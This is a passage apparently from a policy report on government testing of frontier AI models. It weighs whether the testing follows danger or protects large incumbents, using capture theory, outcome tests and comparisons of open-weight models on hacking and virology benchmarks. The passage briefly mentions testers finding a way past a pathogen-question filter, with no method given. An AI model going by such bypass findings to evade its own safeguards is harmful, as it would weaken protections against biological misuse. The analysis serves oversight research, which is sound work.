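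The credential would be worth much more if it came with legal privileges. OpenAI proposed something like this in March 2025, when it asked the White House for a voluntary federal partnership whose members would get relief from state AI laws. Companies outside the partnership would still have had to comply with every state's rules, while their tested competitors would not. In 2026 OpenAI published a fuller plan for governing frontier AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan describes preemption, the replacement of state laws by a federal one, in far more detail than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. Congress has not enacted either proposal. If it ever exempts companies with testing agreements from state law, and only a few companies are allowed to have those agreements,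 the critics will have a very strong case.

### Testing as a cost

In one version of the argument, large companies accept the burden of testing now because they expect it to become compulsory later and to weigh more heavily on small competitors.

A company that takes part in testing has to prepare a version of its model with reduced safeguards, give outsiders secure access to it and answer their questions. In its 2025 account, Anthropic mentions daily contact with the testers and frequent technical sessions. No company appears to have published the hours involved, but even on a generous guess, the cost would be a much larger share of revenue for smaller companies. If testing occupied ten employees all year at $1 million each, it would cost $10 million. That is about 0.015% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course for in August, according to Kahn. It would be 2% of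 revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and half for a start-up that earns $20 million.

Testing can also delay a release, which hurts a start-up more than an established company. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release. A month is a long time when a newer model may take the lead within a quarter. An established company can keep selling its existing models while it waits, and it can run the government's tests alongside its own. A start-up waiting to release its only product earns nothing until the tests are over.

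For now, small companies can avoid these costs by not taking part. The cost version therefore depends on what happens if testing becomes compulsory, which Anthropic openly wants. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was time for binding regulation, and compared frontier models with aircraft, which have to pass technical tests. He set out five principles for a law on 30 November, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

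- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, or even a training run, under a defined legal process.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
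- A "speed limit" would stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. It might include a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Sacks replied on X that this was regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He added that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use. His point about fixed costs is sound economics, and the percentages above illustrate it. Whether he is right about small custom models depends on whether the rules would cover them, and Anthropic's published proposals suggest the rules would not.

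Amodei had already answered a similar accusation in August. Kahn quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting developers below a certain size. Kahn accepts that large companies find it easier to comply with rules, and compares AI with restaurants. Food safety rules probably favour big chains somewhat, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The analogy is imperfect because starting an AI company costs much more than opening a restaurant. If only a few companies can afford to compete, losing two to compliance costs would matter much more.

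### What the size exemptions do

The cost version of this argument would be much stronger if the existing laws on frontier AI applied equally to everyone, but most of them exempt small developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that California's choices in carrying out the law affect AI governance elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, proposes a similar cutoff between large and small developers for a federal law.

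The table compares them with the European Union's AI Act. Training compute, a rough measure of scale, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Rule | Training compute above which it applies | Company size above which the main duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act (as amended) | 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
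| European Union, AI Act (rules on systemic risk) | 10²⁵ operations | None |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | 10²⁵ operations | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

None of the three laws makes a developer submit its model to a government test before release. California makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks. Developers that train a frontier model but fall below the revenue line must still publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. The European Union makes developers of models trained with the most computing power evaluate them and reduce their risks.

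A revenue threshold limits the share of a covered company's revenue that a fixed cost can take. With the hypothetical $10 million bill, no company covered by the main Californian duties would pay more than 2% of its revenue. The start-up that would have lost half its revenue is exempt from those duties and would pay nothing towards them. Anthropic's proposal has the same effect for companies covered because of their revenue, although it would also cover a company with little revenue and a very large research budget. Exempting most small companies is hard to reconcile with a plan to drive them out, unless Anthropic expects the exemptions to disappear.

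Exemptions for smaller companies may come under pressure and shrink. In the European Union, using enough computing power to train a model is sufficient to bring it under the rules on systemic risk, so cheaper computing will gradually bring in smaller companies. The accompanying code of practice offers small companies simpler ways to comply but doesn't exempt them. Anthropic says that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

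DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, shows the reason for that flexibility. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters used for each piece of text, times the number of pieces. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters in use and 14.8 trillion pieces, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one, yet many developers around the world have downloaded the model and built on it.

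After giving Sacks's objection, VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their protections. This gives defenders of compulsory testing a dilemma, because a law that covers those models would address more of the danger than one that exempts them, but would also impose the costs that Sacks describes on small developers. Government-funded testing would ease the dilemma, since small developers would not have to pay the evaluators, but they would still lose time.

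How long developers wait for testing depends on the number of evaluators. In August Sacks warned that a regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". CAISI completed a little over 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month. If it received five models a month under a new law and kept working at that pace, 36 models would be waiting after a year, and a developer joining the queue would wait 18 months. Even a rule that charged small companies no fees could then seriously harm them, particularly if officials dealt first with the companies they already knew.

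Anthropic's framework would avoid a single queue by letting developers use qualified private evaluators, but Anthropic concedes that this field is not yet mature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rapidly increasing the number of auditors and would apply the strictest audits to the most advanced developers. Sacks is probably right about queues if a testing law takes effect before enough evaluators exist. His case is weaker against a law that starts with a few large companies and expands as the number of evaluators grows.

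Some of Amodei's other proposals would hurt competitors more directly. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China, block Chinese companies' remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation. Several developers of open-weight models would lose from these measures, and Anthropic would gain. Amodei justifies them on security grounds, and the link between distillation and dangerous abilities gives him some support. But whatever the motive, they would raise rivals' costs, with no exemption based on company size.

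### The White House accord

The companies' most visible joint step in 2026 was the White House accord of September. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, started it, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* and Stan (2026) described more fully in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who were seated together at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft. Huang helped gather support, and administration officials had some part in shaping the text.

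The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models for dangers, including biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an external auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee all of it. Companies will also meet regularly to set standards.

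Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he called the accord "morally binding" and promised the same day that the government would not limit AI's development. Weeks earlier, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) noted that industry would run both oversight models then under consideration.

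An industry that drafts its own rules and polices its own members looks a lot like Stigler's account of regulation. Critics of the industry who don't oppose regulation object too. Shortly before the accord, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether AI companies should be allowed to regulate themselves, and observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. But capture can mean either weak rules for the industry or strict rules that keep others out. So far the accord fits the first much better, because it puts no duty on companies that did not sign and gives government testers no role.

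The accord could still become a barrier for small developers. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices, so complying requires relatively little of them. A small developer would have to create an audit team and find independent directors. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to put these measures into law. If Congress did so without a size exemption, the result would resemble the $50 test example. Microsoft and Amazon both sent leaders to the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Evidently, they did not think the gain in reputation outweighed their reservations.

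### Answers to the charge

Defenders reply first that testing is voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the June order gives the government no power to approve or block a release. A start-up can release a model without asking CAISI. There is therefore no legal barrier today, but the reply is weaker about the future because voluntary schemes often become compulsory. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, sees the order as a basis for a workable regulatory system and regrets that the president did not make it mandatory. Conner goes further and calls the administration's framework a de facto licensing system. After the restrictions on Fable 5 and the pressure on Meta, a large company might well hesitate to refuse a test.

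That pressure on a large company to accept testing weakens the critics' case, because the credential version implies that large companies should be eager for it. The companies weren't happy with the proposed vetting of their models either. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry that had bet on Trump's hands-off approach and was now reeling, with some people missing Biden-era regulation. Established companies weren't united in seeking barriers in 2024 either. They split over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it.

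The companies have since moved closer together on regulation. VandeHei and Allen report that on the day Amodei published his five principles, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable AI should be allowed to become, and Hassabis endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Leaders of four of the five companies with testing agreements now want binding limits or an international pact. Their commercial position has strengthened since 2024, which fits the cost version. Their models have also become much more capable, and many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe that the strongest internal models can no longer be released safely.

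Anthropic has also accepted delays that no law required. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it work on improving future ones, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have little reason to do this. But a company in the lead can absorb a short delay more easily than any other, and the delay makes its case for regulation more credible.

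The last reply is that fixing a dangerous product benefits the public. When UK AISI finds a way past a filter on questions about pathogens and the company closes it, the people an attack might have harmed benefit most. The company also gets a better product, but people don't object when a food company gains customers by making its food safer. The critics can then object only that the government helps some companies and not others, which is an argument for testing more companies rather than none.

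The help is also small financially. If CAISI's whole $10 million budget were split evenly among the five companies with agreements, each would get $2 million a year, or about 0.003% of Anthropic's expected revenue. The budget understates the value of access to cleared weapons experts, but free testing is still very unlikely to be what keeps these companies ahead. If the arrangement protects them, it is more likely to do so through what officials tell them in private, or through the terms of a law that Congress has not yet passed.

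## What each explanation predicts

The government will mostly test a handful of large companies if danger appears first at the frontier and testers are scarce, but also if testing protects incumbents. The short list of companies with agreements therefore can't show which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires observations that the explanations predict differently.

Stigler would still have concluded from the list that testing exists for the five companies' sake, since they benefit from it. In 1975 he advised economists to look at who gains from a regulation, because "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) uses a mathematical model to explain why this inference fails.

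### How a neutral regulator can favour established firms

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, asked whether large, old firms would still do better than small, new ones under a regulator that no company had influenced. His main example was the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines for sale in the United States.

In Carpenter's model, the regulator doesn't know how dangerous a new drug is. It watches the trial results come in, and each one improves its estimate a little. Delay is costly because patients want the drug, but approving a dangerous drug would do lasting damage to the regulator's reputation. The regulator therefore approves the drug once its estimate of the danger falls to a certain level. Put simply:

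danger the regulator will accept = benefit of approval − value of waiting to learn more

Waiting is valuable when the regulator is very uncertain, so the regulator holds unfamiliar products to a stricter standard. Some of the uncertainty is about the firm, since some firms make safer products than others. Carpenter sets the uncertainty about a new firm (measured as a variance) at 1. After the regulator has approved n of the firm's drugs and has no others under review, the uncertainty is 1/(n + 1), or 0.2 after four approvals. The regulator will therefore tend to approve that firm's fifth drug sooner than a newcomer's first, even if the trial results are identical. Up to a point, this holds even when the familiar firm has a worse safety record than average.

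Firms that enter a market early have another advantage. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 40% of them, or 400 people. An equally good second drug would cure 40% of the remaining 600, or 240 people, so fewer patients would press for its approval and the regulator would have less reason to hurry. Leaving aside drugs still in development, the second drug would have to cure 67% of the remaining patients to be as urgent as the first.

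Large firms submit more products and tend to enter markets earlier, so they wait less even though the regulator applies the same rule to everyone. Carpenter doesn't rule out capture, and points out that political influence and familiarity can reinforce each other. He suggests separating the two by comparing firms with the same number of past submissions. If familiarity explains the advantage of large firms, most or all of it should disappear in that comparison.

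Some of this applies to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with CAISI for almost two years before the other three companies signed. Officials already knew how to get access to their models and whom to call about a problem, which makes the next test easier to arrange even without any improper influence. If familiarity alone explains the focus on these companies, a small developer that had been tested several times should get the same treatment as a large one with the same history. No small developer is publicly known to have such a history with CAISI, so nobody can make the comparison yet.

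But the Food and Drug Administration waits for firms to apply, whereas CAISI can approach a developer and ask for access. An office that chooses which developers to test has a reason to prefer unfamiliar ones, because it learns more from them. By Carpenter's formula, fully understanding one more product reduces uncertainty from 1 to 0.5 for a new firm, but only from 0.2 to 0.17 for a firm with four approved products, so the regulator learns 15 times as much about the new firm. Familiarity can explain why tests of the five companies run smoothly, but it is a poor explanation for never approaching a capable outsider.

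### What it takes to show capture

Some advantages do come from capture, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out what a person who alleges it should have to prove. They define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. An accuser needs to provide:

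- an account of what the public interest requires, specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong
- evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's
- evidence that the industry meant this to happen and did something effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

One reasonable view is that weapons testing serves the public interest when testers work where they are likely to prevent the most harm. To show that testing had shifted away from this goal, a critic might find that officials had dropped a dangerous model from their schedule to make room for a safer one. The critic would then need evidence that a company caused the change, such as a request to the officials or a rule it had drafted.

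Much of the public argument is about motive, which Carpenter and Moss consider insufficient to prove capture. They write that if neighbours hear a father and son arguing a few days before someone murders the father, the police have good reason to investigate the son but not enough evidence to convict him. Their historical example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the commission that regulated the railroads to come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, though scholars have often cited it as proof of capture.

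Sacks's accusation that Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture is also a claim about what a company wants. OpenAI's request for relief from state AI laws is better evidence, because it shows both intent and action. But Congress has not granted the relief, so the request has not changed policy.

Evidence that the companies benefited is also not enough to show that the testing's focus protects them. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every policy redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. OpenAI and Anthropic gained from the testers' feedback, but they would have gained from honest and well-targeted testing too.

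Testing can protect incumbents even if nobody intends it to. If a conscientious official has no time to test a start-up's model, and the start-up loses customers as a result, testing has protected its competitors. Showing that those competitors captured the testing process would also require evidence of what they did.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when industry influence makes a regulation less useful but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong when the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. Proof that companies had influenced CAISI's choices would therefore not be enough to justify closing the centre. Carpenter and Moss describe a further type, "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that apply to itself. In weapons testing, that would mean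 lenient tests for the five companies rather than obstacles for their competitors.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their strict standard may miss some real cases. That risk is considerable here because CAISI publishes little and evidence of a company's influence might exist only in private messages.

### Observations that tell the explanations apart

The table shows what to expect if testing follows the danger, if it is a credential that outsiders can't get, and if it is a cost that burdens small developers most.

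| Situation | If testing follows danger | If testing is a credential | If testing is a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model reaches a new level of ability in biology | A weapons test within weeks, and a request for earlier access to the next model | No test, or a very late one | Pressure on the developer to take part in testing |
| The testing budget grows | The new testers go wherever the most danger remains unexamined | The new testers do more work with the same companies | The government draws in more developers, who bear their own costs |
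| A small developer with a capable model asks for a test | Officials accept, or put it in a queue ordered by danger | Officials refuse, or test weaker models from the established companies first | Officials accept |
| Officials write a rule for choosing models | It names abilities and applies to any developer whose model has them | It names companies, or requires an existing relationship | It covers small developers without exemptions or financial help |

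Capable open-weight models are the most useful case because the two versions of the protection argument make different predictions about them. If one of these models matches the abilities that led companies to add safeguards in 2025, but the government never tests it for weapons risk, that counts against the view that testing follows danger, since the model is dangerous by the companies' own standard. It fits the credential version, because the developer lacks its competitors' standing. It counts against the cost version, because a developer that isn't asked to take part in testing bears no cost.

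Each of these inferences has limits. A government that follows danger would ignore an open-weight model that is far behind, so the inference holds only if the model is capable. Even then, the government might reasonably give a released model a quick set of questions and save the virologists for a model it can still change. The cost version depends mainly on what a future law requires, so the text of that law will be better evidence than which models go untested today. Testing a downloaded copy would not support the cost version, because it takes none of the developer's time.

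A rough calculation shows how far one such case should change someone's mind. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, at 33% each, and that the government and the developer would test a capable open-weight model together 70% of the time if testing follows danger or is a cost, but 20% of the time if it is a credential. These figures are invented. If no test takes place, the credential explanation rises to 57% and the other two fall to 21% each.

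Outsiders usually know only that nobody has announced a test. If the government announces half of its tests, the lack of an announcement only raises the probability of the credential version to 41% and lowers each of the others to about 30%. CAISI's secrecy therefore makes it harder for critics to prove their case and for the centre to clear itself.

Budget evidence also needs care, because spending more on the same five companies may be the best way to find danger if the tests of frontier models are still too shallow. It would be more suspicious if testers spent a third month on one company's model before they had spent a day on a capable model from a developer outside the five.

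A refusal to test a model is also hard to interpret without a comparable model from another developer. Officials who choose models by danger will turn away any developer's weak models. Some companies with agreements also release small open-weight models. If officials test these but turn away equally capable models from small developers, they are choosing by company rather than danger. If they turn away both, the refusals fit the danger explanation.

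The wording of a selection rule can mislead too. A list of companies may work well if officials add any newcomer that reaches the frontier, while a neutral-looking limit on training compute would miss a model like DeepSeek-V3. Changes to the list when a new developer catches up are therefore better evidence than the rule's wording.

### Comparing models on either side of the line

If testing follows danger, the government shouldn't be able to find more danger by moving a test from one model to another. Economists check this kind of claim with a method that goes back to Gary Becker's 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination*. If a bank lends to minority applicants only when they are exceptionally creditworthy, those borrowers will repay more often than the bank's white borrowers, which reveals the double standard.

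*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001) applied the idea to police, using nearly 1,600 car searches on a Maryland motorway between 1995 and 1999. Black motorists were about 18% of drivers but 63% of those searched. Officers found drugs in 34% of the searches of black motorists and 32% of the searches of white motorists. Knowles and colleagues took these similar rates to be consistent with police who wanted to maximise arrests and were not prejudiced against black drivers. The rate for Hispanic motorists was 11%, which suggests that officers searched them on weaker grounds, although there were only 97 such searches.

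These figures are average hit rates, but the theory is about marginal cases, the ones that only just lead to a search. Knowles and colleagues could use averages because they assumed that drivers respond to the police. If officers searched one group too rarely, more of its members would carry drugs, until a search of any driver was equally likely to find them. AI models don't adjust in this way. A developer may add safeguards if it expects a test, but what the model can do without them depends little on the government's plans.

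Without that assumption, averages can mislead. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. Some white drivers have a 75% chance, some black drivers have a 50% chance, and all other drivers have a 1% chance. Searches then succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for black drivers, although the officers use the same standard for both. Averages may have misled in a similar way in Raleigh, North Carolina, where searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%). This made the police seem harder on white drivers. But the paper estimates that officers searched black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was about 6%, and white drivers only when it was about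 9%.

Becker and his successors wrote about lenders and police officers, and this report extends their test to AI evaluations. That means comparing the least suspicious models that the government tests with the most suspicious ones that it doesn't. The table gives two invented cases. Each percentage is the chance, judged beforehand, that a full weapons test would find a serious new danger.

| | Case A | Case B |
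|---|---|---|
| Tested models from companies with agreements | 25%, 20%, 15% | 40%, 16%, 4% |
| Average of these | 20% | 20% |
| Tested models from other developers | 12%, 10% | 12%, 10% |
| Average of these | 11% | 11% |
| Most suspicious untested model, from another developer | 8% | 8% |
| Effect of testing it instead of the least suspicious model from a company with an agreement | 7 points worse | 4 points better |

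The focus on companies with agreements is justified in case A but not in case B, although the averages are the same and seem to justify it in both. In case A, every tested model is more suspicious than the untested one. In case B, the government tests a 4% model from a favoured company and leaves out an 8% model from someone else. This mistake is fairly small, because moving one of the five tests to the 8% model would raise the average number of dangers found from 0.82 to 0.86, or by about 5%. Even a government that clearly favoured certain companies might lose little safety if it still tested the most dangerous models.

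Hit rates also don't reflect how serious each danger is. Dharmapala showed in a later paper, also titled *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, that the Maryland data fit either prejudice or no prejudice once the analysis allows for more and less serious offences, and for potential offenders whom the police often never see. The problem is worse in weapons testing, where help with a pandemic virus matters far more than help with a well-known toxin.

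Using the harm figures from the earlier example of choosing which model to test, testing the 4% closed model in case B has a value of 3.2. If the 8% model is open-weight and already public, and its developer doesn't cooperate, testing it has a value of only 1.2. Moving the full test to that model would then be a mistake, even though it would find more danger. If the developer cooperated before release, the value would be 19.2, and the outsider's model should clearly be tested first.

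A quick test could still be worthwhile without the developer's cooperation. Suppose a fixed set of questions takes two days and catches half of what a full test would. Its value on the uncooperative developer's model is 0.6, or 0.3 a day, while a full 20-working-day test of the closed model yields 0.16 a day. If testers choose models by how dangerous they are, they should be giving capable open-weight models at least a brief check.

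*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) offers a simpler check that combines the rate of decisions with their success rate and doesn't require finding the margin. Suppose the government tests outsiders' models less often than those of companies with agreements, but finds danger in a larger share of the ones it tests. Under a certain assumption, it follows that outsiders' models have to look more dangerous before the government tests them. If companies with agreements have both a higher testing rate and a larger share of tests that find danger, as they might in cases A and B, the method is inconclusive.

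The assumption is that as models become more dangerous, the share that comes from outsiders steadily rises or steadily falls. Gaebler and Goel found that similar assumptions roughly held for loans, bail decisions and police searches. They expect the assumption to hold when members of each group are about equally hard to judge. CAISI probably does not meet that condition, because it knows much more about the companies it works with than about anyone else.

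There are also far too few tests for firm statistics. Reliably telling a 4% hit rate from an 8% one would take about 550 tests in each group, and CAISI has done only about 40 evaluations on all subjects combined. For now the method is mainly useful for comparing particular pairs of models. In one respect this is easier than with police searches, because independent researchers can download and test an open-weight model that the government has ignored, while nobody ever learns what was in the cars that officers didn't search.

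Even a clear failure would not prove capture. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* explains that such a test can rule out a decision-maker ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome. But the decision-maker may be predicting badly. Doctors make this mistake when ordering medical tests. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* reports that they don't aim tests at the highest-risk patients, which reduces the number of positive results by a third.

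Officials may also have aims besides finding danger. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that the right way to test for bias depends on how closely the decision-maker's choices follow the outcome researchers measure. CAISI might test a model it expects to be safe to try out a new method or keep up a working relationship. It might also leave a dangerous one untested because the developer refused access, or because officials were busy with a model in the news. Any of these could produce case B even if no company asked for anything.

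## How far open and smaller models trail on biology

The danger a government misses by not testing open-weight models depends on how far those models trail the frontier. CAISI has the most detailed official measurements of this gap, but they mostly cover general ability rather than biology.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI borrows a method from exam design called item response theory, which can compare students who sat different papers. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

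chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on about 16 sets of tasks. An old model and a new one can then be compared on the same scale even if they took partly different tests, because other models took both.

CAISI (2026) scores ability in points, much like chess ratings, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. In its April evaluation, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, scored 749. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro gives it about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time, Opus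 4.6 about 76% and GPT-5.4 mini about 43%.

CAISI converts points into months by plotting ability against release date and drawing a straight line through the American frontier models. A model's lag is the time between the date when that line reaches the model's ability and the model's own release. V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

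These figures imply that the American frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month. The statistical uncertainty in V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way, which equals only about two weeks of progress at that rate. The choice of tests matters much more. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, and two of them were not public.

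*How far behind are open models*, an analysis with public data and code, finds the same pattern across many tests, with open models lagging by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even unintentionally. For someone with an unusual problem that no test covers, the longer estimate is probably more realistic.

*Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists shorter average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. But Epoch AI also measured the gap at eight points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. CAISI and Epoch AI may therefore agree about the size of the gap and differ mainly in how they express it in months.

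The lag may be longer than four months for two reasons. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the old frontier in at least 5% of resampled results, which *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) calls a generous definition. Closed developers also don't release some of their strongest models, so comparing only released models can understate the lag.

### The gap depends on the subject

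Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025, and about level in hacking with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses a different index, matched it with a model only 3.4 months older.

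These figures are weak evidence about biology. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation weighted five subjects equally, and one of them combined biology with physics and chemistry. Even if biology made up a third of that subject, it would account for only about 7% of the overall estimate. A model could be far better or worse at biology than at everything else without its overall lag changing much.

Scores on individual tests vary widely. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The last column shows how many times higher Mythos Preview's odds of success are than GLM-5.2's, with each score treated as a success rate.

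| Test | What a model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 4.9 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 5.6 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 2.9 |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | 74.5 | 83.0 | 1.7 |
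| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 99.5 | 2.8 |

GLM-5.2 is far behind on attacks and long programming jobs, but close behind on science. On GPQA Diamond, it scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9). DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the same pattern in April. It was eight months behind overall, but it beat the two-month-old Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience by 74% to 72% and trailed it by one point on GPQA Diamond.

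The pattern goes back at least to November 2025, when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi scored 83.8 to GPT-5's 86.9 on the science test GPQA, but only 40.0 to GPT-5's 73.5 on the hacking test Cybench. OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, beat Kimi by almost 10 points on Cybench but trailed it by more than 12 on GPQA.

Science scores look close partly because of the tests themselves. Mythos Preview's lead of 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond is smaller than the standard error of either score, so it could easily be chance. Its lead of 8.5 points on FrontierScience is about twice the standard error of the difference, so a real gap is likely, but its size is uncertain.

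Near-perfect scores also hide differences in another way. On the mathematics test, GLM-5.2 gets about 14 answers in 1,000 wrong and Mythos Preview about 5, so a gap of less than one point could mean nearly three times as many mistakes. But the test has only 30 problems, too few to tell whether the difference is real. And once two models can answer almost every question, their scores don't show which could handle harder ones. Every leading model is close to that point on GPQA.

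The science tests also leave out much of what a weapons tester would want to know. Their questions have settled answers, and CAISI ran only the olympiad half of FrontierScience and skipped the research problems. A person growing a virus has to work out why the cells died, judge an unclear image and decide what to try next. A model that does badly on olympiad questions is unlikely to help much with those tasks, but a high score doesn't mean it would.

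Open models could trail the frontier most on long tasks. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks with dozens of steps. UK AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and warns that its results don't extend to other abilities. Still, planning and carrying out a biology project seems to resemble a long task more than an exam. If open models have the same weakness there, their science scores understate how far they trail on weapons work.

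### Tests of biology itself

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, is the closest thing to a standard public measure. It is one of the three public biology tests that AI companies use most often, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Many of its 322 questions include images, and many rely on knowledge that scientists learn in the lab rather than from papers.

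*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. GPT-5.5 reached 52.0% in April 2026. OpenAI's newest flagship, released in November, scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The leading score rose about 8 points in the year after o3 and another 9 in the next seven months.

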